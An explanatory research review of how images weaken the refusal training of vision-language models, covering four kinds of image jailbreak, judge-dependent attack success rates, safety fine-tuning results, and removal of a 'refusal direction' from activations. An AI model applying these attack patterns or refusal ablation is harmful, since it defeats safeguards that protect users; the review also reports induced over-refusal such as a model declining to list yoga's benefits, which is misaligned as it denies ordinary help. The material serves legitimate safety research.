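# Why adversarial images and text can get past the safety training of vision-language models

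## How vision-language models read images and learn to refuse

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to ask questions about photographs, read scanned documents, interpret charts and operate software through screenshots. Most vision-language models contain a large language model, the kind of system behind text chatbots, which developers train to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. Images are effective in jailbreaks, since vision-language models often answer a harmful request that comes with a picture, or is partly inside one, even though they refuse the same request in plain text.

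To explain this failure, researchers have to inspect the numbers inside a model while it runs. Companies that sell access to closed models don't allow this, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights).

### From a picture to the first word of the reply

When a user gives a typical vision-language model a photograph of a lemon cake and types "How do I make this?", three components handle the input: an *image encoder*, a *projector* and a *language backbone*. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which set the pattern for many open models. LLaVA connected an existing image encoder, CLIP, to an existing language model, Vicuna, using a single matrix as the projector.

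The image encoder is a neural network that turns pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It first cuts the image into small squares called patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open model family from Google. The encoder divides an image 896 pixels square into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and computes one vector for each of the 4,096 patches. The model then averages the vectors of neighbouring patches, which shrinks the grid to 16 by 16 and leaves 256 vectors for the whole image.

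These vectors are of no use to the backbone yet. A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector of fixed length for each. The projector converts the encoder's vectors to that length. In LLaVA the conversion is one multiplication,

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $Z_v$ stands for the encoder's vectors, $W$ for a matrix learned in training and $H_v$ for the resulting *visual tokens*. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has a small two-layer network in place of the matrix, and it merges each block of two by two image features into one visual token, as the Qwen Team (2025) describes in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. A visual token stands where a word vector would stand, but it differs from one in an important respect. Word vectors come from a finite list, one for each entry in the vocabulary, while a visual token can be any vector that the projector is able to produce.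 Safety training on text never exposed the backbone to most of those.

The backbone now receives one sequence of the 256 visual tokens of the cake, the tokens of the question, and a few formatting tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. From here on, the model works like a text-only model, repeatedly predicting the next token. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that models of this class output only text.

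The backbone is a stack of *layers*, 34 of them in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Each layer takes in one vector per token and puts out an updated vector per token. The vector that a layer holds for one token is an *activation*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, write the process as

$$h^{(l+1)} = \text{TransformerBlock}_l(h^{(l)})$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the joined sequence of visual and word tokens and $l$ counts the layers. Two operations take place inside each block. A feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately, and *attention* moves information from one position to another. For a given position the layer computes a query vector $q$, and for every position $i$ from which it may draw information, a key vector $k_i$. The weight on position $i$ is

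$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

with $d$ the length of the vectors. The weights add up to one, so attention to the picture comes at the expense of attention to the words.

A causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so information flows only forward through the input. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes this mask in its description of the standard design. When the image of the cake comes before the question, its visual tokens cannot take up anything from the question, but the question's word tokens can draw on the image. Only the last token of the input can draw on everything.

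The model also uses that last token to produce its reply. It multiplies the token's final-layer activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The first word of the reply therefore depends on a single vector, and the image can affect that word only through information that attention carries into this vector. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) therefore read activations at this position. When they intervene in the model's output, they change only the first generated token, because it largely determines how the text continues. For example, a reply that begins with "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal.

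Some recent models feed image information into the backbone at more than one depth. Besides the usual image input, Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them to the activations in the first three layers of the backbone. IBM's Granite models do something similar at several layers, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026). This makes it harder to say at which layer an image starts to have an effect.

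### How refusal gets into the model

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers then train it to refuse, mainly by two methods.

In supervised training they collect harmful requests and pair each with a suitable refusal. Training then adjusts the weights to make the refusal more probable, token by token. It minimises

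$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ the refusal's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Harmless requests with helpful answers belong in the same mixture. Without them the model would drift towards refusing everything, and refusal of harmless requests (*over-refusal*) is a common side effect even with them.

In preference training, the model produces two replies to the same request, and a person or another model marks the better one. For a harmful request, the better reply is normally the refusal. Developers can train a separate reward model to predict these choices and then train the language model to earn higher scores from it, or they can adjust the language model directly to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

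Both methods shift the model's weights so that certain patterns of activation lead to the opening words of a refusal. They don't store a list of forbidden subjects that the model could check an image against. Whether a picture of a forbidden thing produces the same pattern as its name depends on how well the training generalises, and the image training that follows does little to ensure that it does. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained LLaVA in two stages, neither of which aimed to teach refusal. The first used 595,000 pairs of images and captions and changed only the projection matrix. The second used 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about everyday photographs, and changed both the matrix and the backbone.

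Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, conclude that vision-language models inherit most of their safety from the language models they are built on. They gave harmful text to several vision-language models and their underlying language models, and measured how often each avoided a toxic reply. On text about guns, LLaVA-1.6 did so in 51.94% of cases and its underlying language model in 52.46%. On text about knives, the figures were 88.73% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 89.01% for Qwen-7B-Chat. Learning to process images had barely changed how the models handled harmful text, but they failed far more often on images with the same content.

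Much of the preference for text comes from the difficulty of collecting unsafe multimodal examples, which D'Incà and colleagues say is substantially greater than for written ones. Besides the text, a multimodal example needs a suitable picture and a judgment of the two together, since a harmless question and a harmless photograph can add up to a harmful request.

Newer training recipes are much larger, but their published descriptions do not always show a similar expansion of refusal training. The Qwen Team assembled about 1.2 million supervised examples for Qwen3-VL, one third of them text-only, and discarded examples that could generate harmful content. Discarding these examples does not by itself teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A later stage trained the backbone on text alone, with a stronger model as teacher. The team lists helpfulness, factual accuracy and style as its goals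 for preference alignment, and it describes no refusal training for images. Companies leave things out of technical reports, so this omission is weak evidence about what the team did.

### Models trained on images and text from the start

Developers commonly attach an image encoder to a finished language model, but they can also build a *native* multimodal model. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, use this term for a model trained from scratch on all modalities (kinds of input, here images and text) at once, with no pretrained language model or encoder. Early-fusion native models have no image encoder. One linear layer turns raw patches into input vectors, and a single network processes patches and words together. Late-fusion native models keep a separate encoder. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models of various designs and found that late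 fusion had no inherent advantage.

The word "native" has no settled meaning. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Qwen3-VL because image features enter the inner layers of its backbone. Qwen3-VL does not meet the stricter definition, since the Qwen Team started from a pretrained encoder and a Qwen3 language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes that adding vision to a language model pretrained on text is still common.

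Refusal may carry over to pictures more easily in a native model, because its vectors for images and words develop together during pretraining. This can remove a mismatch between the encoder's vectors and a finished backbone. But refusal training comes after pretraining, and if most of its examples are text, a native model also has to generalise refusal from text to pictures.

### Four kinds of attack

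Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse recipes for cake, as a stand-in for something harmful. A user can bring in an image in four ways:

- An image added to an openly harmful text. The user types "Give me a recipe for lemon cake" and attaches a picture, perhaps of an empty park bench.
- Harmful content moved from the text into the picture. The user attaches a photograph of the cake and types "How do I make this?", so that neither the question nor the photograph is a request for a cake recipe by itself.
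- Words rendered as an image. The request for the recipe arrives as a picture of writing, and the model has to read it through the image encoder.
- An optimised perturbation. The user attaches the park bench again, after a computer has changed its pixels slightly to push the model towards an answer.

Real attacks can move content into the picture and render words as an image in one step. Wang and colleagues built a test set in which some versions of a request appear entirely as black writing on a white background. In others, the typed text refers to "the thing in the image", and the image contains only the missing word, also as writing.

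The four cases are worth keeping separate because they leave different things to explain. If the typed text openly asks for the recipe and adding a photograph of a bench stops the model from refusing, the model had all it needed to recognise the request. If the cake appears only in the photograph, the model may have failed to connect it with the question, and perhaps would not have refused even without an attack.

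### Counting successes and refusals

Researchers usually report the effect of an attack as an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Something has to decide which replies count, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call it the *judge*: a function $J$ that takes a reply and the request behind it and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. With one reply $r_i$ to each of $n$ requests $p_i$,

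$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(r_i, p_i)$$

The *refusal rate* is the share of replies that a judge classifies as refusals. It should be high on harmful requests and close to zero on harmless ones, where it measures over-refusal.

Humans can judge whether an attack succeeded, but most studies automate this. A keyword judge searches the reply for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases and counts a reply as a success if it has at least ten characters, contains none of the phrases, and is not an error or block message from the provider. A model judge is a second language model that receives the request and the reply and assesses the reply's meaning. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) counts incoherent or evasive replies as failed attacks even if they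 contain no refusal phrase.

Here are four possible replies to the photograph of the cake and the question "How do I make this?", still assuming that cake recipes are forbidden. The keyword list contains "I'm sorry".

| Reply | Keyword judge | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with cake recipes." | attack failed | attack failed |
| "The picture shows a lemon cake, and you would like to know how to make it." | attack succeeded | attack failed |
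| "I'm sorry your last one sank. Beat butter and sugar, add eggs, flour and lemon, bake for 40 minutes." | attack failed | attack succeeded |
| "Beat butter and sugar, add eggs, flour and lemon, bake for 40 minutes." | attack succeeded | attack succeeded |

Both judges give an attack success rate of 50%, but they disagree on half of the replies. The refusal rate is 50% by keywords and 25% by meaning, because only the first reply is a refusal. The second is neither a refusal nor an answer, so the refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%.

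The two kinds of judge can disagree widely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested three text-only models on 50 harmful requests each. For attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, a keyword judge counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%) and a model judge counted 4 (2.7%). When they read the final replies of one model, Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. A keyword judge could make the same mistake with a vision-language model, counting a reply as a success when it only transcribes the writing in an image or describes the photograph.

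Their model judge follows a published scoring scheme, StrongREJECT, which rates specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5 and sets $r$ to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise:

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A score above 0.5 counts as a success. A reply that does not refuse and earns 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and so counts as a failure, which shows that the choice of threshold can matter a lot. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that when judges disagree, establishing which of them is wrong requires independent labels for the individual replies.

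Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

Studies of refusal in multimodal models judge replies in different ways. D'Incà and colleagues match replies against refusal templates, Xu and colleagues use LLaMA-2-7B to decide whether a reply is toxic, and Wang and colleagues use Qwen3-30B-A3B to identify refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both validly measure the same quantity. A difference between text and image results in one study that uses the same requests, judge and number of attempts for both is therefore much better evidence than a difference between percentages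 from two studies.

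## The gap between refusing text and refusing images

To find out how much an image weakens refusal, researchers have to ask for the same thing twice, once as text and once with an image, and change nothing else. Write $t_i$ for the text version of request $i$ and $v_i$ for the image version, and let $R$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it does not. Over $n$ requests, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R(t_i) - R(v_i)\right]$$

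If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests when they are typed and only 30 of them when they are shown as images, the gap is 60 percentage points. This gap measures the effect of the format only if each typed request $t_i$ and its image version $v_i$ have the same meaning, and in many test sets they do not.

Wang and colleagues made this condition the rule for their test set, AdvBench-Omni. They express it with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $X$ is the original text, $Y$ the converted version and $S$ the meaning, then a good conversion satisfies

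$$I(X;S) \approx I(Y;S)$$

so that the picture reveals as much about what the user wants as the text did. They did not measure these quantities, so the formula states a goal. In practice it led them to avoid image generators, which can alter the meaning, and to render the words themselves as pictures.

### Why many test sets fail the condition

In the cake example, a model might refuse the typed request for a recipe but answer "How do I make this?" when the question accompanies a photograph of the cake. This may be because of the photograph, or because the new wording no longer mentions a cake.

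Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, raise this objection to earlier studies that had moved the harmful content into the image. They add that images convey some kinds of harm poorly. A model can recognise a weapon in a photograph, but fraud, invasion of privacy and economic harm are hard to infer from an image alone, so a model that answers such a request may not have understood what the user wanted. They therefore keep the openly harmful text unchanged and only add an image.

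Generated pictures often lose part of a request's meaning. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, to test models that take audio and video as well as images and text. An image generator illustrated each request, and two other models checked whether the picture matched it. On the first check, 783 of the 972 pictures (80.6%) passed. After a second attempt at the rest, 35 still needed human review. Among the images and videos that failed, the most common faults were a missing object (42.7%) and related but wrong content (31.3%). Without such a check, a test set would compare clear typed requests with pictures that sometimes show something else.

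Even a correct picture is no use if the model cannot read it. Pan and colleagues therefore ask the model a separate, harmless question about what it perceives, and keep only the inputs that it describes correctly. Their conditional attack success rate is

$$\text{C-ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{harmful and understood}}}{N_{\text{understood}}}$$

where the numerator counts harmful answers to inputs the model understood.

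Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests as pictures. It misreads 40 and describes those pictures without refusing. It answers 30 of the other 60 and refuses 30. The share of harmful answers is 30%, but the conditional rate, which counts only the 60 requests it read correctly, is 50%. If a judge counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a success, the attack success rate is 70%.

### What the matched comparisons found

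The widest gaps come from Xu and colleagues, who collected 20,531 images of knives, guns, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography. LLaVA-NEXT, a vision-language model, wrote a caption for each. They then gave each model either the image or its caption, with an instruction to describe the harmful content, and measured how often the model avoided a toxic reply:

| Content | Qwen-VL-Chat, caption | Qwen-VL-Chat, image | LLaVA-1.6, caption | LLaVA-1.6, image |
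|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 88.73% | 5.40% | 43.06% | 1.22% |
| Guns | 86.90% | 5.72% | 51.94% | 1.95% |
| Alcohol | 83.25% | 5.48% | 32.03% | 0.25% |
| Blood | 33.86% | 1.46% | 11.72% | 0.56% |

The gap for knives is 83 points in Qwen-VL-Chat. The gap is smaller in LLaVA-1.6, mainly because that model often failed on the captions too.

These pairs match less closely than the size of the data set suggests. A caption can name a knife that the model has to recognise in the photograph, and the photograph contains a lot that the caption leaves out. Random captioning errors are unlikely to produce a gap of 83 points, but these systematic differences could account for part of it. The task is also mild, since describing a photograph of a bottle of wine is less harmful than helping with a crime. The models are from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are best read as a record of how models behaved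 then.

Wang and colleagues control the meaning more tightly by putting each of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard collection, into eleven forms. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model from Alibaba that takes text, images, audio and video, refused about 97% of the requests presented whole in a single modality, including those written out in full as an image. On this test, moving a complete request from text into an image made little difference to how often the model refused it.

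The model refused fewer requests when a word was left out of the typed text and supplied separately. It refused 78.9% of these requests when the word was written in a picture, 74.2% when it was in a video, and 83.7% when it was in a recording of speech. Another open model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, refused only about half of the requests that combined modalities.

The two parts together mean the same as the original request, but the typed part alone is harmless. Some of the fall in refusal may therefore come from splitting the request, whether the second part is an image or something else. The speech result supports this possibility, because refusal dropped by about 13 points with no image present. A useful control would split each request between two pieces of text, which none of the eleven forms does.

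Adding a blank image to a written request leaves the text unchanged and introduces no harmful content. Wei and colleagues report that a blank image raised the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13% (presumably percentage points) on HADES, a collection of harmful requests with images. Difficulty in recognising harmful pictures cannot explain this result, although it may well contribute when the harm is in the picture. The figure is for one older model on one collection.

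### An apparent conflict over writing in images

In one test, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused nearly every request it read from a picture. However, *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) reports an attack success rate of 82.1% for image inputs to the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The smaller model may simply be less safe, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

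| | Wang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B |
| Requests | AdvBench | Omni-SafetyBench | Omni-SafetyBench |
| Inputs | whole request written in one image | average over image formats | average over eight pairings of text with an image, video or audio |
| Attack succeeds if | the model does not refuse | the model understands and does not refuse | the model understands and gives a harmful answer |
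| Attack success rate | under 10% | 82.1% | 33.5% |

The two benchmarks use different images. The overall average that Guo and colleagues report works out only if their image figure covers three formats. Omni-SafetyBench has exactly three that pair a picture with typed text: a generated scene, a picture of writing, and the two joined together. If these are the three, most of the harm is in the picture and the text refers to it, so the proper comparison in AdvBench-Omni is with the split requests. The larger model failed to refuse 21.1% of those, still far below 82.1%.

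The choice of harmful requests also affects the refusal rate, even without images. When Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on plain text from another collection, HarmBench, it refused only 81.33% of requests. On HoliSafe, a collection of images with text, it refused 48.24% of harmful inputs. The model and the judge were the same as before, so changing the test set can move the refusal rate by tens of points. AdvBench may be unusually easy to refuse, because developers have had access to its requests since 2023 and many of them state the harm bluntly.

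Scoring accounts for another part of the difference. Pan and colleagues tested the same 3-billion-parameter model as Guo and colleagues, with requests from the same benchmark. Of the inputs in two modalities that the model understood, it gave harmful answers to 33.52% and refused 44.67%. At least 21.8% of replies were therefore neither refusals nor harmful. A judge that checks only for refusals would count these as successful attacks, raising the rate to 55.3%. The remaining gap to 82.1% may come from the formats, since the 55.3% includes audio and video, or from the judges. Pan and colleagues take a majority vote of five models, while Guo and colleagues use GPT-5-mini.

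The high refusal rate for pictures of writing in AdvBench-Omni holds for complete requests from one collection and should not be assumed for all such pictures. When Pan and colleagues wrote the harmful phrase in an image and typed an instruction that referred to it, MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful answers to 62.32% of the inputs it understood, compared with 15.62% for the same requests as text.

### Missing or eroded safety training

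A common explanation is that the gap comes from training, which could have caused it in two ways. Training on images may have weakened the refusal that the language backbone had already learned, in which case the finished model should also refuse harmful text less often than the backbone did. Or developers may have taught the model to refuse harmful text but not harmful images, in which case it should still refuse the text but often fail to refuse the images.

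Zong and colleagues published VLGuard, a collection of safety examples with images, in 2024, partly because of the erosion of safety training. Guo and colleagues describe it as addressing safety weaknesses that ordinary visual instruction tuning introduces. This tuning could plausibly introduce such weaknesses because it rewards helpful answers and may include few refusals.

Measurements by Xu and colleagues are evidence against erosion as the main cause. Across three models and seven categories of harmful content, visual training reduced the rate of safe replies to captions by at most 2.85 percentage points, and in two of the 21 comparisons the rate rose slightly. Replacing the caption with the image reduced the rate by 7 to 83 points in the same models, a drop too large for the loss on text to explain. Still, three models are a small sample, and a training recipe that changes the backbone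 more could cause more erosion.

Missing training fits these results better, but a lack of practice with harmful pictures does not explain why a blank one weakens refusal. Visual tuning may instead teach a model to answer whenever a picture is present. From conversations about everyday photographs, such as those used to train LLaVA, a model could learn that an image signals a harmless task, yet still refuse harmful requests sent as text alone. To test this conjecture, researchers could train the same backbone twice, once with ordinary visual data and once with added refusals of harmful text next to harmless photographs, and then repeat the blank-image test.

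Guo and colleagues raise a related objection to the idea that missing examples explain the failure. The models already refuse the same requests in text, so they have the ability to refuse, but it doesn't transfer to images. They attribute this to a shift in the activations, which they can partly correct without new training.

### What safety training on images repairs

If missing training causes the gap, adding that training should close it. Pan and colleagues tested this on MiniCPM-o-2.6 with four sets of safety examples, two with only text and two with both images and text. The table gives the conditional rate of harmful answers, so the gap here is the rate for images minus the rate for text.

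| Safety training added | Text | Writing in an image, with text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.62% | 62.32% | 46.70 |
| HH-Harmless (text only) | 5.72% | 40.48% | 34.76 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text only) | 7.79% | 50.44% | 42.65 |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.62% | 13.56% | 7.94 |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.74% | 15.59% | 9.85 |

Training on text also made the model safer on images, so refusal transfers to some extent. But the model trained on HH-Harmless, which contains only text, gave nearly three times as many harmful answers to images as the one trained on VLGuard, which includes images, even though the two were about equally safe on text. The model evidently learns something from examples with images that it does not learn from text alone. General ability fell slightly. Accuracy on OmniBench, a test of multiple-choice questions about images and sound, dropped from 44.83%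 to 43.70% with VLGuard and to 42.56% with SPA-VL. This test is unlikely to reveal over-refusal, because its questions give a model little reason to refuse.

The repair was weaker for combinations missing from the training examples. After VLGuard training, MiniCPM-o-2.6 still gave harmful answers to 25.20% of requests that combined an image, speech and text. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B after training it on 1,000 VLGuard examples. The attack success rate fell from 82.1% to 34.1% for images and, even though VLGuard contains no audio, from 56.6% to 37.4% for audio, but it rose from 65.6% to 72.8% for video.

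Refusal improved for sound but not for video, which is odd because video is much closer to a still image. The 7-point rise for video comes from one training run with a small sample of the data. The rate also counts only inputs that the judge thought the model had understood, and training may have changed which videos those were. The result is good evidence that the repair did not improve refusal for video, and weaker evidence that it made refusal worse.

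The same study shows how scoring can hide an improvement. After training on 1,000 examples from SPA-VL, the attack success rate was still 63.2% for images and had risen to 88.6% for video. Guo and colleagues describe their SPA-VL examples as pairs in which the preferred reply is harmless and informative and the rejected one is a simple refusal. Training on these pairs discourages plain refusals, but the judge counts every reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack. Some of the replies counted as successful attacks may therefore be the safe explanations that the training was meant to produce. Pan and colleagues, who counted harmful answers, found SPA-VL almost as effective as VLGuard on images.

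Pan and colleagues converted the safety datasets HH-Harmless and VLGuard into four forms (text, image with text, audio with text, and all three) and trained a separate copy of MiniCPM-o-2.6 on each. Training on the form used in the test worked only slightly better than training on the original data, and it recovered the smallest share of the missing safety when the test combined image, audio and text. A shortage of examples in the right form is therefore part of the problem, but the same number of examples also helps less when the model has to combine more inputs.

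### Recent commercial models

The internal studies use open models, and a reader may wonder whether leading commercial systems still have the gap. A 2026 version of Omni-SafetyBench includes four Gemini models from Google, which Pan and colleagues chose because their interface accepts text, audio and visual input together. The table shows the conditional rate of harmful answers:

| Model | One modality | Two modalities | Text, audio and image or video |
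|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.92% | 25.63% | 36.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.25% | 9.34% | 11.28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.87% | 20.53% | 28.76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.83% | 19.76% | 27.54% |

All four models gave harmful answers more often when a request combined modalities. Gemini 3 Pro gave them almost three times as often with two modalities as with one, and on this benchmark it did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single-modality figures average results for text, images, video and audio, so they do not isolate the effect of an image. The requests also contained no optimised perturbations, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

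*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, succeeded on 40.9% of requests when the harm was conveyed visually and 10.7% when it was conveyed in equivalent text. A request counted as a success if any of five attempts worked. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, and these results do not show how those models handle images.

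## Refusal as a direction and how it is measured layer by layer

To find out why an image makes a model refuse less often, researchers need to measure refusal inside the model, before it writes its first word, as well as in its replies. Studies of vision-language models mostly borrow their internal measure from research on text-only models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, depended largely on one direction in the activations.

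An activation made of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Researchers had already found directions for sentiment, truth and humour, and had changed what models wrote by shifting activations along these directions.

### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at every layer, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. In general, if $A$ is a set of inputs that lead to refusal and $B$ is a comparison set, the refusal direction at layer $l$ is the difference of their means:

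$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h^{(l)}(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h^{(l)}(x)$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies within each set, such as a request's subject or length, and leaves what differs consistently between the two sets.

The team calculated this difference at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's message and the reply, which gave many candidate directions for each model. They chose one by experiment. Removing it had to make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests while leaving its replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged, and adding it had to make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the opening word of a refusal. The chosen directions came from layers between about a quarter and three quarters of the way through the models.

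To remove a direction, they subtracted from each activation its component along the arrow. With $\hat r$ for the arrow scaled to length one,

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Before the direction was removed, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Afterward they refused far fewer. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did little damage to most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it did not simply break them. However, every model became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

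Removing the refusal direction did not suppress refusal equally well in every case. With the direction removed, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Llama-2 7B did so for 79.9% without a system prompt, but for only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which tells it to be safe. Something besides the removed direction was evidently still supporting refusal in that model. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing the direction, which might represent harm or danger, or no concept that has a name.

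### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that the activations at some layer consist of only two numbers. Requests that the model refuses have the average (4, 0), and requests that it answers have the average (0, 0). The refusal direction is then

$$r = (4, 0) - (0, 0) = (4, 0), \qquad \hat r = (1, 0)$$

The horizontal axis measures refusal, and the vertical axis stands for everything else in the activation. A harmful request typed as text lands at $h = (3.5, 0.2)$. Its *projection* onto the refusal direction is

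$$\hat r \cdot h = 1 \times 3.5 + 0 \times 0.2 = 3.5$$

This is close to the refused average of 4, so the model will probably refuse. Removing the direction moves the request to (0, 0.2), where the first coordinate matches the answered average.

Papers measure this position differently. Guo and colleagues multiply the activation by $r$ without scaling $r$ to length one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of two text models, uses the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets the average harmless request to 0 and the average harmful one to 1. The table applies each measure to the request above and to a point in the same direction but a tenth as far from the origin.

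| Measure | Formula | Value at (3.5, 0.2) | Value at (0.35, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | $\hat r \cdot h$ | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Unscaled projection | $r \cdot h$ | 14 | 1.4 |
| Cosine | $\hat r \cdot h / \lVert h \rVert$ | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Position between the averages | $r \cdot (h - \mu_B)/\lVert r \rVert^2$ | 0.875 | 0.0875 |

Here $\mu_B$ is the average of the comparison set. The cosine ignores the length of the activation, which helps when comparing layers whose activations differ in size but can make a weak signal look strong. A position between two averages is easier to interpret than a cosine. In Qwen3-VL-8B, harmful requests to locate something in an image averaged 0.23 on the scale in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* before fine-tuning and 0.56 after, while the average for harmless requests rose only from 0.15 to 0.25.

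### Which inputs to compare

The example left open which requests make up the two averages. Papers choose differently and still use the name "refusal direction", or a similar one, for the result. To see why the choice matters, assume that harmful content and refusal each shift an activation by a fixed amount:

$$h = c + H\,a + R\,b$$

Here $c$ is the activation for a harmless request that the model answers. $H$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and $R$ is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The vector $a$ is the shift due to harmful content, and $b$ is the shift that goes with refusal. Real models are more complicated, but this simplified description is enough to show what each comparison measures. Suppose the model refuses a share $p$ of the harmful requests and a share $q$ of the harmless ones.

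Two of the studies in the next table subtract in the opposite order, so their arrows point away from refusal. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) draws its arrow from unsafe to safe text. Wei and colleagues use only harmful requests with images, and draw their arrow from the average for refused requests to the average for answered ones. This compliance direction would be (−1, 0) in the two-dimensional example.

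| Comparison | Studies | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful against harmless | Arditi and colleagues; Zou and colleagues (reversed); *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* | $a + (p-q)\,b$ |
| Refused harmful against accepted harmless | D'Incà and colleagues | $a + b$ |
| Refused harmful against answered harmful | Guo and colleagues; Wei and colleagues (reversed) | $b$ |

Any comparison of harmful with harmless requests therefore mixes harmfulness with refusal. Also selecting requests by whether the model refused them does not help if every refused request is harmful and every accepted one is harmless. For a well-trained chat model, $p$ is close to 1 and $q$ is close to 0, so both ways of selecting requests give almost the same direction. If an image lowers the projection onto this direction, the model may have detected less harm, or it may have detected the harm but produced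 a weaker refusal signal. Comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered removes harmfulness from the comparison, because both groups are harmful.

That holds only if the two groups are equally harmful. Models are probably more likely to answer mild or vaguely worded requests, so the difference between the groups would still partly reflect harmfulness. The same caution applies to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, which compares refused with non-refused prompts from one safety dataset, BeaverTails. Answered harmful requests can also be scarce. A model that refuses 97% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, about the rate Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, answers only about 16, and an average over 16 activations is noisy.

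### Reading information from a layer

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its reply. For example, a researcher could tell from the activations that a request is in French, even if the model refuses French and English requests equally often. Researchers can use several methods to detect what information is present, but to learn whether the model uses it, they have to change it and observe whether the reply changes.

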